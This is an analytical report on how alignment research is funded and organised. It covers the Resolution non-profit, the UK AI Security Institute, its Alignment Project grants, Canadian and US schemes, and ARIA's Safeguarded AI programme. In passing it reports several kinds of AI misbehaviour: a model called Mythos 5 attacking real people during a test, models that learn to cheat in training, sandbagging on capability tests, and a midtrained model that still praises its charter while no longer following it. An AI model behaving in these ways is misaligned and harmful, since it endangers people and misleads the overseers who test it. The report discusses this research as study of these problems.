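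Making a third of the money conditional is sensible in a field short of people, because it reduces the risk of paying for posts that can't be filled. But it also gives Resolution a financial reason to hire quickly, and the quickest way to do that is to recruit people who already work on alignment.

Resolution says its pay is well above what non-profits and universities offer, though it won't match the shares that AI companies give their staff. None of the founders has said pay was a reason for leaving the institute. Pay will probably matter more to the next people choosing between the institute and Resolution.

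### The case for a large independent organisation

The founders believe that superintelligent AI may arrive within a few years, and that companies' experiments can't provide enough confidence in advance that it will be safe. They have no single approach they expect to work, so they want to pursue many at once and use AI to speed up the research. Resolution gives several reasons for doing both in one organisation, although a network of small groups could also do them.

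The main reason is that one field may be able to fill another's gaps. For example, a proof about debate is only useful if real training reaches the point that the proof assumes. Debate theory can't show whether it will, but learning theory, Timaeus's speciality, might. Learning theory, in turn, might show when in training to intervene but not what behaviour to aim for, and scalable oversight could help with that. The founders worry that if separate organisations share ideas only every six months, they will do so just a handful of times before superintelligence arrives.

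When an institute backs several techniques that share a gap, such as exploration hacking, the people working on them would be more likely to notice that they are stuck on the same problem if they talked every day. But the benefit depends on learning theory being useful. The experts in O'Brien and colleagues' survey ranked the area closest to learning theory last, although very few of them rated it.

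Security is another reason to form a single organisation. Companies now keep some of their best models from general release, and they may refuse to share them with a non-profit that could be hacked. Good security has large fixed costs. If it cost $4 million a year, an organisation of 80 people would pay $50,000 per person, while ten separate groups of eight would each pay $500,000 per person. The founders also expect a single organisation to raise money more easily, at first $100 million to $150 million and later at least ten times as much if the research goes well.

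They considered joining a company, which would have given them access to models. They decided against it partly because they want to be free to publicise their findings if they find only reasons to think that alignment is very hard ("we might need to yell"). They also think that most safety research at companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental, and that someone hired to try something different could easily be drawn into more urgent work.

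The same thing could happen inside Resolution, as the founders acknowledge. They plan to give a few research directors a lot of freedom over hiring, direction and culture. But the directors all report to Irving and the organisation has only one funder, so its range of approaches may be narrower than that of several independent groups with the same money.

The founders also admit that Resolution may worsen the shortage of experienced researchers by "attempting to recruit the same people". It doesn't currently plan to hire early-career people who would need a lot of mentoring, and it accepts that this may reduce their opportunities. This could do lasting damage, because fewer senior researchers might be left to train junior ones. In the earlier example, 20 senior researchers could train 80 junior ones in five years. If five of the 20 joined Resolution and stopped supervising, the other 15 could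 train only 60.

Resolution hopes to limit the harm by publishing openly, sharing tools and working with organisations that train newcomers. These measures help people who already have a job in the field more than those looking for their first supervisor. National institutes are better placed to help the latter because they are good at hiring junior staff, but they would need enough senior people to supervise the new hires.

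### What remains at the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute still does alignment research. It lists alignment among its work on solutions, along with safeguards and control, and in October it published its investigation of why Mythos 5 attacked real people. In June it was recruiting for a team on model transparency, according to its *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advert.

Irving described some of the institute's recent experiments to 80,000 Hours. In one, researchers trained a model to behave consistently and found that this could make its written reasoning harder to follow. Companies read this reasoning to check what their models are doing. A separate study found that lighter training avoided the side effect. The institute has also used open-weight models to study a problem that Anthropic had found in its own models, in which a model that learns to cheat in training can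 start to misbehave in unrelated ways.

This research is useful, and most of it doesn't depend on access to companies' models, but it is very different from proofs about debate. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute listed one vacancy under alignment, to lead work on modelling and reducing the risks of AI agents. It was also inviting research directors to express interest. The institute seems to be moving towards experiments and nearer-term risks, though a few job adverts are weak evidence of a research plan.

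The institute has also lost some of the people best able to judge theoretical work. Its alignment team ran The Alignment Project, which funds this kind of research. Other technical leaders have taken on more duties. In September, Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology adviser, became its vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

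Britain loses people who could explain to a minister at short notice what a proof means, although British researchers can still use any research Resolution publishes from Berkeley. Irving's advisory role partly makes up for that loss, but it needs limits because Resolution could one day apply for British grants, and its co-founder shouldn't then advise the institute on who gets them.

### Can the institute be independent of companies?

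The UK institute works closely with the companies whose models it tests. The British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and OpenAI that July, and the AI Security Institute has since expanded its work with Google DeepMind through a research memorandum. Such memoranda generally state what each side intends to do but do not create a legal duty to do it. OpenAI also contributed to The Alignment Project, and OpenAI and Anthropic have promised computing power and credits to the new biosecurity laboratory.

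An institute that relies on companies for access to their models may have a conflict of interest. A company can end its cooperation at any time, so researchers have a reason to soften criticism or avoid contentious topics, even if nobody makes a threat. This influence may be hard to see because its effect would mostly be research that the institute never began.

People also move between the institute and AI companies. The institute's staff include senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and some will presumably return to companies. Ian Hogarth, who co-founded the institute, was an early investor in Anthropic, and The Star reports that he sold his stake to avoid a conflict of interest.

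One reply is that refusing to work with companies would be worse, because the institute would then see new models only after the public did. Cash gifts are also small compared with the institute's budget, so the government could easily replace them. Companies have most influence through access to unreleased models, which is much harder to replace.

The institute has also published findings that its partners can't have welcomed. One example is its investigation of Mythos 5, though the attacks happened during the institute's own test, so they would have been hard to keep secret and embarrassed the institute too. The results on GPT-6.2 Astra are better evidence of independence, because they were unflattering to a company that had given the institute money.

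These cases show that the institute can criticise a partner, but not how often it chooses not to. According to The Star, the institute shows much of its work only to selected companies and government bodies. Some secrecy is necessary, because a description of how to get round a model's safeguards would help criminals. But an outsider can't tell whether a result was withheld for security or to please a company.

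Some protections already exist. The AI Security Institute's *People Operations Lead* advert lists the Business Appointment rules among the procedures the institute enforces. Under these rules, officials who leave may need permission before taking an outside job, and the government can impose conditions such as a waiting period. Publishing the senior appointments made without open competition lets outsiders see who was hired this way. But these measures cover staff, and the institute depends on companies mostly because it needs access to their models. Agreements that give a company a set period to fix a weakness but no veto over publication would help, as would letting a parliamentary committee see a confidential list of withheld results.

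Foundational research is less exposed to this problem than testing, since theorists need no company's permission to study debate and experimenters can often use open-weight models. This gives institutes that want to protect their independence another reason to fund it. Non-profits may still face the problem to some degree. Resolution plans to raise money from more sources later, and it notes that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's stock market flotation may soon bring a lot of new money into AI safety. If Resolution accepted any of that money and then persuaded the world to slow AI down, some of its donors could lose money.

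Parliament could give the UK institute a legal right to test models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. This would make it harder for a company to punish criticism by withholding a model it wanted to sell in Britain. It would help less with a request like the White House's in September, because a company facing conflicting demands from two governments might release the model later in Britain, or not at all.

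## Funding outside researchers through open calls

An institute that can't hire all the researchers it needs can pay people who work elsewhere. One way is an open call, in which outside researchers propose projects and a funder chooses which to support. The UK institute's largest open call is The Alignment Project, which opened on 30 July 2025 and announced its first 60 grants on 20 February 2026. It attracted economists and physicists as well as people already in the field. But it took nearly seven months to announce those grants, turned down more than nine in ten proposals, and hasn't yet had a second round.

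### Applying

The fund started with over £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That was a large sum for this field. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* put it at about $20 million and estimated that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder of this work, had spent around $12 million on technical alignment and oversight in the previous year.

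UK AISI asked for proposals on two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Its *Our priority research areas* divides these questions into problems for separate disciplines. Many of the problems are gaps in safety arguments, restated for outside specialists. Applicants could also propose work that wasn't on the list.

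Researchers in any country could apply, from universities, non-profits or companies, even if they came from a field such as complexity theory and had never worked on AI. The lead applicant needed an employment contract with the host organisation, which ruled out most PhD students, but the institute offered to look for hosts for independent researchers. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that career changers without much research experience can apply, but are less likely to succeed without evidence of having delivered work in the field.

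Applicants first had six weeks, until 10 September, to send a short expression of interest with a rough budget. The institute received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries.

### Choosing 60 projects

UK AISI's *How to apply* lists five criteria for proposals. Each had to be relevant to the fund's aims, feasible within its budget, innovative and "actionable", and come from a team that seemed able to deliver it. An innovative proposal had to go beyond small improvements on existing work, and an actionable one needed tangible outputs that someone could use, for example in policy or in building safer systems.

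Proposals had to pass all five criteria. A proposal with an independent 80 percent chance of passing each one would have only a 33 percent chance of passing them all. The rule probably favours solid proposals over strange ones, since a strange idea is likely to look weak on at least one criterion. Actionability is also hard for a mathematician to show, because a proof might matter only in combination with results that nobody has yet. However, the institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between quick and slow results.

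It planned to review first-stage applications within about a week, which meant about 160 every working day for the 800 it received. It shortlisted 101, or about one in eight, and gave each a "research sponsor", an expert who spent three or four weeks helping the applicants improve their plan and budget. A panel then assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. The sponsors couldn't sit on the panel, because they might have argued for proposals they had helped write. Each funder could also score applications by its own criteria.

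Sixty of the 101 shortlisted proposals received funding, which is at most 7.5 percent of all applications. According to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*, the successful applicants came from eight countries, so applicants from at least 34 of the 42 countries represented received nothing.

### The funding gap

The institute had planned to tell applicants its decisions between 5 and 19 November. On 27 November, Irving (2025) was still looking for money. He wrote on Bluesky that about 100 of the applications were very promising, which left a funding gap of £13 million to £17 million. Adding the original £15 million puts the total cost of the promising projects at about £28 million to £32 million, or roughly £300,000 each.

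In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, UK AISI announced that new backers had brought in another £12 million by February. That is close to the lower end of Irving's range, but 41 of the 101 shortlisted proposals were not funded. The panel may have found many of them weaker than they first looked, or the successful ones may have cost more than Irving expected. If the 60 projects share £27 million equally, each gets £450,000, which is 50% more than his figures imply.

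That average is uncertain because sources differ on the fund's total and on how much of it the institute has awarded. The government described £27 million as "available" in February, while UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* says the first round awarded over £27 million. Resolution, whose founders include the people who ran the fund, calls it the "£30m Alignment Project". At £30 million, the average would be £500,000. If £5 million of the £27 million is computing credits, the average in cash would be about £370,000.

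The announcements give amounts for only three backers. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, nearly half of the new money. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, offered up to £5 million in credits. Canada's CIFAR committed C$1 million, or about £500,000. If all of this counts towards the £27 million, the UK institute and the remaining backers provided about £16 million, so the government's own share is below that. The remaining backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, the Australian institute, the philanthropic funder Schmidt Sciences, two other British public research funders and several smaller charitable and venture capital funds.

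Taking money from AI companies raises the same doubts about independence that apply to the institute as a whole, but the timing of OpenAI's gift limited the company's influence. OpenAI said the money would fund more of the projects that experts had already vetted, and that it would play no part in selecting them. The gift paid for about 12 projects at £450,000 each. Good proposals were already waiting for funding when it arrived, so it was unusually clear, for a donation to a shared fund, that the money paid for research that would otherwise have gone unfunded.

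### The terms of a grant

Grants range from £50,000 to £1 million, and most projects last six months to two years, with one year as the default. For projects it funds directly, the UK institute recommends only four to six months in its guidance, which might be long enough for an experiment but is very short for theory.

Short grants also make hiring hard. At the institute's webinar, applicants pointed out that they were supposed to start within about two weeks of signing an agreement, which left no time to recruit anyone. If a university needs three months to hire a researcher for a one-year project, it loses a quarter of the project's time. The institute replied that applicants could build recruitment into their timetables and start later if necessary.

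The institute pays grants monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their progress. This protects public money but favours organisations with savings. A team that spends £450,000 over a year, or £37,500 a month, needs £75,000 of its own if payments arrive two months late. In exceptional cases, the institute may pay one instalment in advance.

Besides cash, successful applicants can ask for cloud computing credits, and an alignment expert at the institute can advise them throughout the project, typically in monthly calls. The advice matters most to newcomers, who may know their own field well but not which of its problems matter for AI. Companies can also receive venture capital from private backers in return for a share of the business.

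The grants can't pay for training because the institute expects teams to already have the skills they need. They can pay PhD students, but only for work within the project, so they don't cover a full doctorate. An open call on these terms can bring trained people into safety research but does little to train more of them.

### Three funded projects

The institute described three of the 60 projects in detail.

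LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is trying to build Scientist AI, a system that is safe by design. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two parts communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible so that it is less likely to deceive. The system also tracks the sources of its information to help it separate fact from opinion.

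This is LawZero's main idea, so the organisation would probably have pursued it without a British grant, though perhaps more slowly. Bengio is also on the fund's advisory board. Under the rules, assessors had to consider conflicts of interest, and a separate panel and board chose the projects. But in a small field, the same people will often advise funders and apply to them, which is a reason to publish who stepped aside from which decision.

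**More predictable training.** Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford University are working on optimisers, the methods that adjust a model's weights during training. Most optimisers work roughly like a ball rolling downhill with friction, where height stands for the model's error, and it is hard to predict which valley the ball will end up in. Their method, Energy Conserving Descent, removes the friction. The ball instead gets heavier as the error falls, so it slows down and spends more time near good solutions. In theory, the chance that training ends at a particular setting of the weights, Θ, is

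p(Θ) ∝ (F(Θ) − F₀)^(−ηd/2)

Here F is the error at that setting, F₀ is the lowest error the researchers expect, d is the number of weights, and η sets how strongly the method favours low error. If the formula holds for large models, researchers could predict where training is likely to end and perhaps steer it towards safer solutions.

In January 2026, before the award, Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam explained in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* why the method had done badly on transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. Parts of a transformer's weights can rotate together without changing what the model does, and the method's simulated ball wastes energy on this rotation. When they added small random biases to prevent the rotation, the method did about as well as SOAP, a leading optimiser, on a model with 124 million weights. That model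 is tiny by today's standards, and the grant will pay for tests at a more useful scale.

This project could also speed up AI development. Silverstein and colleagues present their work partly as a way to "further accelerate progress in artificial intelligence", and an optimiser that needs less memory would make training cheaper for everyone. The five selection criteria should include whether a project might speed up AI development, but none of them does.

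Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to set rules so that people who know more than the rule-maker still do what the rule-maker wants. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and colleagues are applying it to AI, and their project produced one of the fund's first results.

### Early results

*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, September 2026) studies an AI system whose abilities and aims are both unknown. In the basic model, a person wants the system's action a to match the situation θ, and loses (a − θ)² if it doesn't. The system loses (a − θ − b)², where b is its bias. For example, if the right amount to spend is £100 and b is 20, the system prefers to spend £120. The person tests the system, then decides which actions to permit.

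A capable system can deliberately do badly on tests, which is called sandbagging, but a weak one can't fake abilities it lacks. If more capable systems are also less biased, the person deciding how much freedom to give a system can reward good test results with more freedom, and capable systems have no reason to hide what they can do. Bergemann and colleagues prove that the person then does as well as if they had known each system's abilities and aims from the start.

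If more capable systems are more biased, the person would want to give them less freedom, so the more capable systems would pretend to be weak. The best policy is then to give every system the same permissions and ignore what it reveals about itself.

This matters to governments because companies already use tests of this kind to decide how widely to release a model. The proof doesn't show which case applies to real models, and it assumes that a system behaves as if it had stable preferences, but it identifies a relationship that experimenters could measure. It is also a good example of what an open call is for, because two well-known economists turned to the problem and had a usable result within about six months of the award.

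The Alignment Project also helped pay for experiments on alignment midtraining by Arcadia Impact, a non-profit. Companies can't show a model how to behave in every situation it might meet. In midtraining, they train the model on many documents about the principles it should follow, before training it on examples of good behaviour. They hope it will then apply the principles in new situations.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) gave a model a made-up job picking ships for trading runs. They gave it documents about a charter of fair rules, then trained it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. When the researchers replaced 164 of the examples with ones that put profit first, that fell to 13 percent. The model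 still endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a company that only asked it about its principles would have missed the change.

They also left two of the charter's seven rules out of the later examples. Midtraining raised how often one model followed those two rules from 19 to 53 percent, which is still too low to rely on. Baines and colleagues acknowledge that companies may use better methods than the ones the researchers could reproduce from public information.

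A company that relied on midtraining would have little reason to publish a finding like this, so the research is a good use of public money. It is weaker evidence that the open call brings in new people, because Arcadia Impact already worked on AI safety. One of the researchers is at Resolution, and Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, also helped fund the work.

### The missing second round

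When UK AISI announced the 60 grants, it said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026, and it repeated this on the project's website in March. By August, it had changed the website to say that it was "unlikely" to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer further academic grants.

The institute gave no reason, but two seem plausible. The alignment team had lost its leaders to Resolution, and the institute may not have had enough people to judge hundreds of proposals on subjects such as complexity theory. Or it may have run out of money, if it had already awarded everything it raised. The £120 million that the Treasury promised the institute in October could solve a shortage of money more easily than a shortage of reviewers.

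The change of plan hurts people who had relied on the original one. About 700 applicants failed at the first stage and received no individual feedback, but the rules invited them to revise their proposals for later rounds. The change also affects the winners. One-year grants that began in early 2026 will end in early 2027, and an economist or physicist who has just become useful to the field may then return to subjects with steadier funding.

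The institute could have planned for this by holding some money back. A fifth of the £27 million would have paid for 12 extensions, each the size of an average grant, for the projects that were going best. The first round would then have funded 12 fewer projects.

### Other open calls

The UK institute has run two smaller schemes, and Canada funds research through a programme at CIFAR.

| Scheme | Subject | Size of each grant | Projects funded | Source |
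|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Alignment Project | Alignment and control | £50,000 to £1 million | 60 of more than 800 | UK AISI |
| Systemic Safety Grants | Effects of AI on society and infrastructure | Up to £200,000 | 20 of more than 300 | UK AISI |
| Challenge Fund | Safety and security, including misuse | £50,000 to £200,000 | Not published with the call | UK AISI |
| Canada's programme at CIFAR | AI safety in general | C$165,000 for one year in the latest four | 16 by February 2026 | Brooks |

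The Systemic Safety Grants came first. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI resilience* describes how more than 150 outside reviewers cut over 300 applications to 82, which an expert panel assessed before the institute picked 20. The success rate was slightly lower than The Alignment Project's, and the average grant was less than half the size. Most of the projects concern the use of AI in places such as hospitals, courts and financial markets, so little of this money went to foundational research. An exception is an Oxford project on how AI should choose between two options when neither is better than the other.

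For this scheme, the institute left much of the reviewing to Britain's main public research funders, which can call on many experts. This saves the institute's own researchers time, but outside reviewers who know a discipline well may not know which of its problems matter for alignment. For The Alignment Project, the institute chose to do the initial screening itself.

The Challenge Fund, launched in March 2025, accepted applications continuously instead of in one batch. UK AISI's *Grants* promises a decision in eight to ten weeks: two to four for a first answer, about two to write a full application, and up to four more for the decision. The Alignment Project had planned to be just as quick, but it announced its awards 23 weeks after its deadline, though it may have told some applicants earlier. Accepting applications continuously spreads out the reviewing, but reviewers can't compare all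 the proposals before the money is spent.

The Challenge Fund also asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The Alignment Project's criteria don't include this, though whether the research would happen anyway is the most important thing for a public funder to know. Applicants have an incentive to say they need the money, so a funder should also ask what else they have applied for and what they would do if it turned them down.

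Canada joined The Alignment Project instead of running its own alignment competition. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects will each receive C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. Funding all four would cost C$660,000 for one year and C$1.32 million for two, so the C$1 million commitment would cover a second year for about half of them. By joining, Canada got an existing selection process and kept its money for Canadian researchers.

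One of the four projects deals with failures too rare to show up in ordinary testing. To be 95 percent confident that a model fails less than once in a million attempts, a tester would need about three million attempts without a failure. Bei Jiang, a statistician and fellow at the Alberta institute Amii, will borrow methods from other fields that estimate rare events (Amii, 2026). These methods could help with safety arguments for debate, which depend on how often a system makes serious mistakes.

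The Canadian programme has begun to produce papers, but its contribution to them can be hard to isolate. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), a study related to models' tendency to tell users what they want to hear, acknowledges support from the programme, the German research ministry, Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Cooperative AI Foundation. Any one of these five backers might have made little difference.

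The National Science Foundation, which funds university research in general, started the closest American equivalent, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in 2023 with support from Open Philanthropy. The programme had a planned budget of about $20 million, and the foundation announced $10.9 million in awards that autumn. The foundation asked for ways to guarantee the safety of whole systems that learn, and many of the projects concerned robots and other autonomous machines. Only part of this foundational research bears on the kind of models The Alignment Project covers. The US centre didn't run the programme, so the American officials who test frontier models work in a different agency from those who fund this kind of research.

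### Are open calls worth the trouble?

Open calls are most useful when a funder doesn't know who has the best ideas. The UK institute could hardly have known in advance which of 466 institutions had someone with a useful approach to alignment. It might have thought of approaching Bergemann and Morris, but probably not a string theorist who had developed a new optimiser. The institute could easily publish how many of the 60 teams were new to the field, which would be a good measure of the call's success.

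Applicants do a lot of unpaid work. If an expression of interest takes two days and a full application takes ten, the applicants together spent about 2,600 working days, or 12 years of one person's time, and nearly three quarters of that went into proposals that failed. At a full cost of £250,000 a year per researcher, this time cost about £3 million, equal to 11 percent of the fund. Some applicants will use their plans elsewhere, so not all of the work is wasted. The two-stage process also saved a great deal of work, since full applications from all 800 applicants would have taken 8,000 days.

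Open calls also spread money unevenly across problems. If 60 projects fell at random across 30 equally important problems, about four of the problems would get no project, while others would get several. A selection board can even this out, but it can only choose among the proposals it receives. This is a serious weakness for alignment, because a safety argument fails if any of its essential parts is missing. The institute can nudge applicants towards the gaps through its list of problems and its research sponsors, but it can't make anyone work on exploration hacking if no good researcher wants to.

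Speed depends more on how a funder organises itself. Coefficient Giving took six weeks to agree a grant to Resolution worth more than four times The Alignment Project's whole fund. It could move quickly because it was judging one team with a long record, which an open call can't assume applicants have. A public funder also has to treat applicants fairly and account for its spending. But the UK institute expected to decide in ten weeks, according to its timetable, and it was still raising money after that. Next time, it could secure the money first, or publish a ranked list of projects so that new donors can fund the next one as soon as they join.

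## Funding programmes built around one research plan

An open call can leave nobody working on an essential problem. A directed programme is meant to avoid this by starting from a research plan. A programme director writes the plan, often called a thesis, and splits it into technical areas that depend on each other. The director then commissions teams for each area and can stop or redirect their work. Teams still compete for funding, but for work the director has defined.

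The best-known funder of this kind is DARPA, the US defence research agency. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is separate from the UK institute, borrowed DARPA's model. ARIA's directors usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, and ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) argues that this deadline forces them to cut projects that aren't working.

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme has a budget of £59 million (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*), more than twice that of The Alignment Project. It began in mid-2024 and ends in late 2027. ARIA has cancelled the programme's £18 million machine learning grant, replaced its director and moved its practical work into cyber security.

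### Proving that an AI system is safe to use

The original plan came from David Dalrymple, a software engineer who became the programme's first director. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, argued that testing gives too little assurance because testers can't try everything. Suppose a company wants an AI system to balance supply and demand on an electricity grid. Even thousands of test runs without a failure would cover only the kinds of weather, demand and equipment faults that came up in them. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee of the form

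for every C in I, P(harm | C) ≤ p

Here, I is the set of all plausible starting conditions, C is one of them, and p is the highest acceptable chance of harm. The set can be infinite, so only a proof can cover all of it.

The proof needs a world model, a mathematical description of the relevant part of the world. For the grid, this model would describe how generators respond, how demand varies and how power lines fail. The proof also needs a safety specification, a precise statement of what counts as safe. In Dalrymple's example, there must be less than a 1 in 10,000 chance that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. The last part is a proof certificate, an argument that the AI meets the specification, written so that a simple program can check it.

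Frontier AI models help experts write the world model and then search for the proof themselves, while people audit the world model and the specification. Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checker rejects any proof with a mistake. Dalrymple called this arrangement a gatekeeper, since a system can run only if it passes. A revised plan from May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, adds monitoring during use. If the real grid stopped behaving like the world model, for instance, a simpler backup controller could take over.

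Dalrymple also hoped to change how the world develops AI. He thought companies and governments might agree to use only AI behind gatekeepers if the gatekeepers could make it safe enough within 15 years and it could meanwhile deliver over 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI.

### Technical areas and teams

Each technical area was supposed to answer an objection. The theory and software teams would show that people can specify safety in the real world. Machine learning researchers would show that a provably safe AI system can perform well, and the applications teams would show that industry would use one.

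The areas had to fit together. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a single goal for all the theory teams, a "dissertation-length definition" of the languages for writing models, specifications and proofs. Software developers would turn this into a toolkit, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised £14.2 million for that work. ARIA's *TA2 Phase 2 programme solicitation call* offered one grant for the entire machine learning agenda. The applications teams would prepare for use in particular industries. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that two of these teams were led from Oxford.

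| Area | Teams and money | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 22 projects | At least seven had closed by September 2026 | ARIA |
| Software and interfaces | £14.2 million offered, for three to six teams | Expanded | Innovate UK Business Connect; Ammann |
| Social and governance questions | Six teams | Remains part of the plan | ARIA; Ammann |
| Machine learning | £18 million offered, for one non-profit | Cancelled in 2025 | ARIA |
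| Applications in industry | Nine teams | Second round cancelled in 2026 | University of Oxford; ARIA |
| Cyber security | £22 million for eight projects | Added in 2026 | ARIA |

The sums in the table add up to £54 million. That would leave under £5 million for the other 37 projects, so some of the money probably appears in more than one row.

### Why ARIA changed course

The machine learning grant was meant to develop AI that could use the toolkit. ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals, and applications were due on 1 October 2025. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably fund none of them. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), he recalls that ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop the process immediately. The chief executive agreed in a call soon afterwards.

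Dalrymple's reason was that frontier models were improving faster than he had expected, so he thought many of the skills the grant would pay for would "come online soon by default". ARIA moved the £18 million to the toolkit, which companies seemed less likely to build. The decision was hard on the applicants, but it freed a sum equal to two thirds of The Alignment Project's fund.

In 2026 ARIA also cancelled the second round of industrial applications. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make high-risk models openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false. Open availability matters because a gatekeeper restrains an AI system only if the system's operator chooses to use one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme therefore turned to helping society withstand attacks, starting with cyber security.

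The programme also changed directors after almost three years, when Dalrymple became a technical adviser and Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, took over. In October 2026 ARIA still listed Ammann as programme director, but by late November the team list on its page showed nobody in that role, without explanation. The list may be awaiting an update, but a long vacancy would be a problem for a programme that relies heavily on its director's judgement.

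Stopping the £18 million grant looks like a good decision. The shift to cyber security is harder to judge, because it moved money from an attempt to make powerful AI safe to a field where banks and power companies have their own reasons to pay. The two aims overlap, though. One purpose of the new projects is to contain AI agents, and a better toolkit for proofs could still help someone build a gatekeeper later.

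### Results so far

The programme has produced more groundwork than working systems. The start-up HASH interviewed over 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. It is now working with industrial partners on tools that could cut costs and deliver more drugs on time. Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers, who each lead a theory project, wrote an April 2026 paper on combining proofs that parts of a system are stable into a proof about the whole. The paper is on Ammann's reading list.

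These are reasonable results for a programme that has run for about two and a half years. But Dalrymple planned to end it with a gatekeeper protecting a real system in daily use, and ARIA still describes its demonstrations as future work.

### Can anyone specify safety in the real world?

The main objection to Safeguarded AI is that the real world is too complicated to describe well enough for a proof. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* notes that this kind of research "does require that we solve ontology", meaning someone has to decide which things a world model should contain and how they relate.

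Dalrymple's sample specification shows how easily a definition of safety can go wrong. It excludes harm to people who would have been harmed anyway if the AI had done nothing. An electricity grid that nobody balanced would soon fail and harm many people, so an AI controller could cause serious blackouts and still meet the specification. A better version would compare the AI with the grid's existing operators and state what period the 1 in 10,000 limit on the chance of harm covers. If it covers a day, the chance of harm over a year could be as high as 3.6 percent.

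A world model can also omit something important. Dalrymple gives the example of a lockdown during an epidemic, which changes when people use electricity. If the engineers who modelled a grid hadn't thought of lockdowns, their proof could be correct and still fail to protect anyone during one.

To avoid relying on a single, complete description of the world, the programme's theorists are designing languages in which experts can combine models from different fields, such as an epidemic model and a grid model. The languages also distinguish known probabilities from unknown ones, so a model can include possibilities whose odds nobody knows. A proof then holds as long as the real world stays within the range the model allows. Widening the range reduces the risk of leaving something out, but if the model allows almost anything, no useful system will pass.

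This is only a partial answer. People can inspect the assumptions, which is an advantage over a model trained on examples, but inspection may not reveal what is missing. The best test would have been to try the method on physical systems, but ARIA has cancelled the funding round that would have paid for it.

The objection has less force in cyber security. In its May 2026 call for proposals, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026) argues that an attacker who can only send data to a computer can affect it in only a limited set of ways, which researchers could in principle describe completely. There is also a precedent in HACMS, an earlier DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, now ARIA's chief executive. HACMS used proofs to secure the software of real vehicles, including a manned helicopter, and the software withstood determined attempts to break into it.

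However, ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks of this kind. The rest comes from methods such as tricking an employee, which no proof about software can prevent. ARIA also accepts that specifications for software can be incomplete, so the call included money for an independent team of attackers. Projects run in eight-week cycles, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for the attackers to try to break it, and one week to review the results and choose a new target.

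### What AI-written proofs change

Until recently, proofs about software were too expensive for most uses. ARIA's call gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system. Verifying its 9,300 lines of code took about 27 person-years, or about one and a half lines per person per working day. At £250,000 per researcher per year, that work would cost nearly £7 million.

AI can now write many such proofs. The call cites a 2025 benchmark in which researchers asked AI models to write programs for 12,504 specifications and prove that each program met its specification. The models succeeded on 82 percent of tasks in Dafny, a language designed for verification, but on only 27 percent in Lean, which mathematicians also use. Current models would presumably do better.

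Even the lower success rate is useful, because a failed proof wastes only computing time. The checker rejects it and the model can try again. By contrast, ordinary code written by a model can pass every test and still contain a serious flaw.

In that benchmark, though, the models received ready-made specifications. AI-written proofs do little to show whether a specification matches what people want, and writing and auditing specifications may soon take more effort than any other part of the work. If they take a fifth of the effort now and AI reduces the rest by a factor of 100, the total effort still falls by slightly less than a factor of five. AI can help with specifications too, but an untrustworthy model could introduce a flaw that the checker wouldn't catch, because it only checks proofs against the specification.

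It is also much easier to prove things about a program that an AI system has written than about the AI system itself. Ammann warns that researchers may not be able to find a conventional proof that a neural network will keep a power grid stable. They might instead train a second network to act as a certificate, which can be far easier to check than to find. A method like this could keep a controller within set limits, but it wouldn't show that a general-purpose model is honest, because nobody has a mathematical definition of honesty that covers everything such a model might say.

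### Scaling Trust

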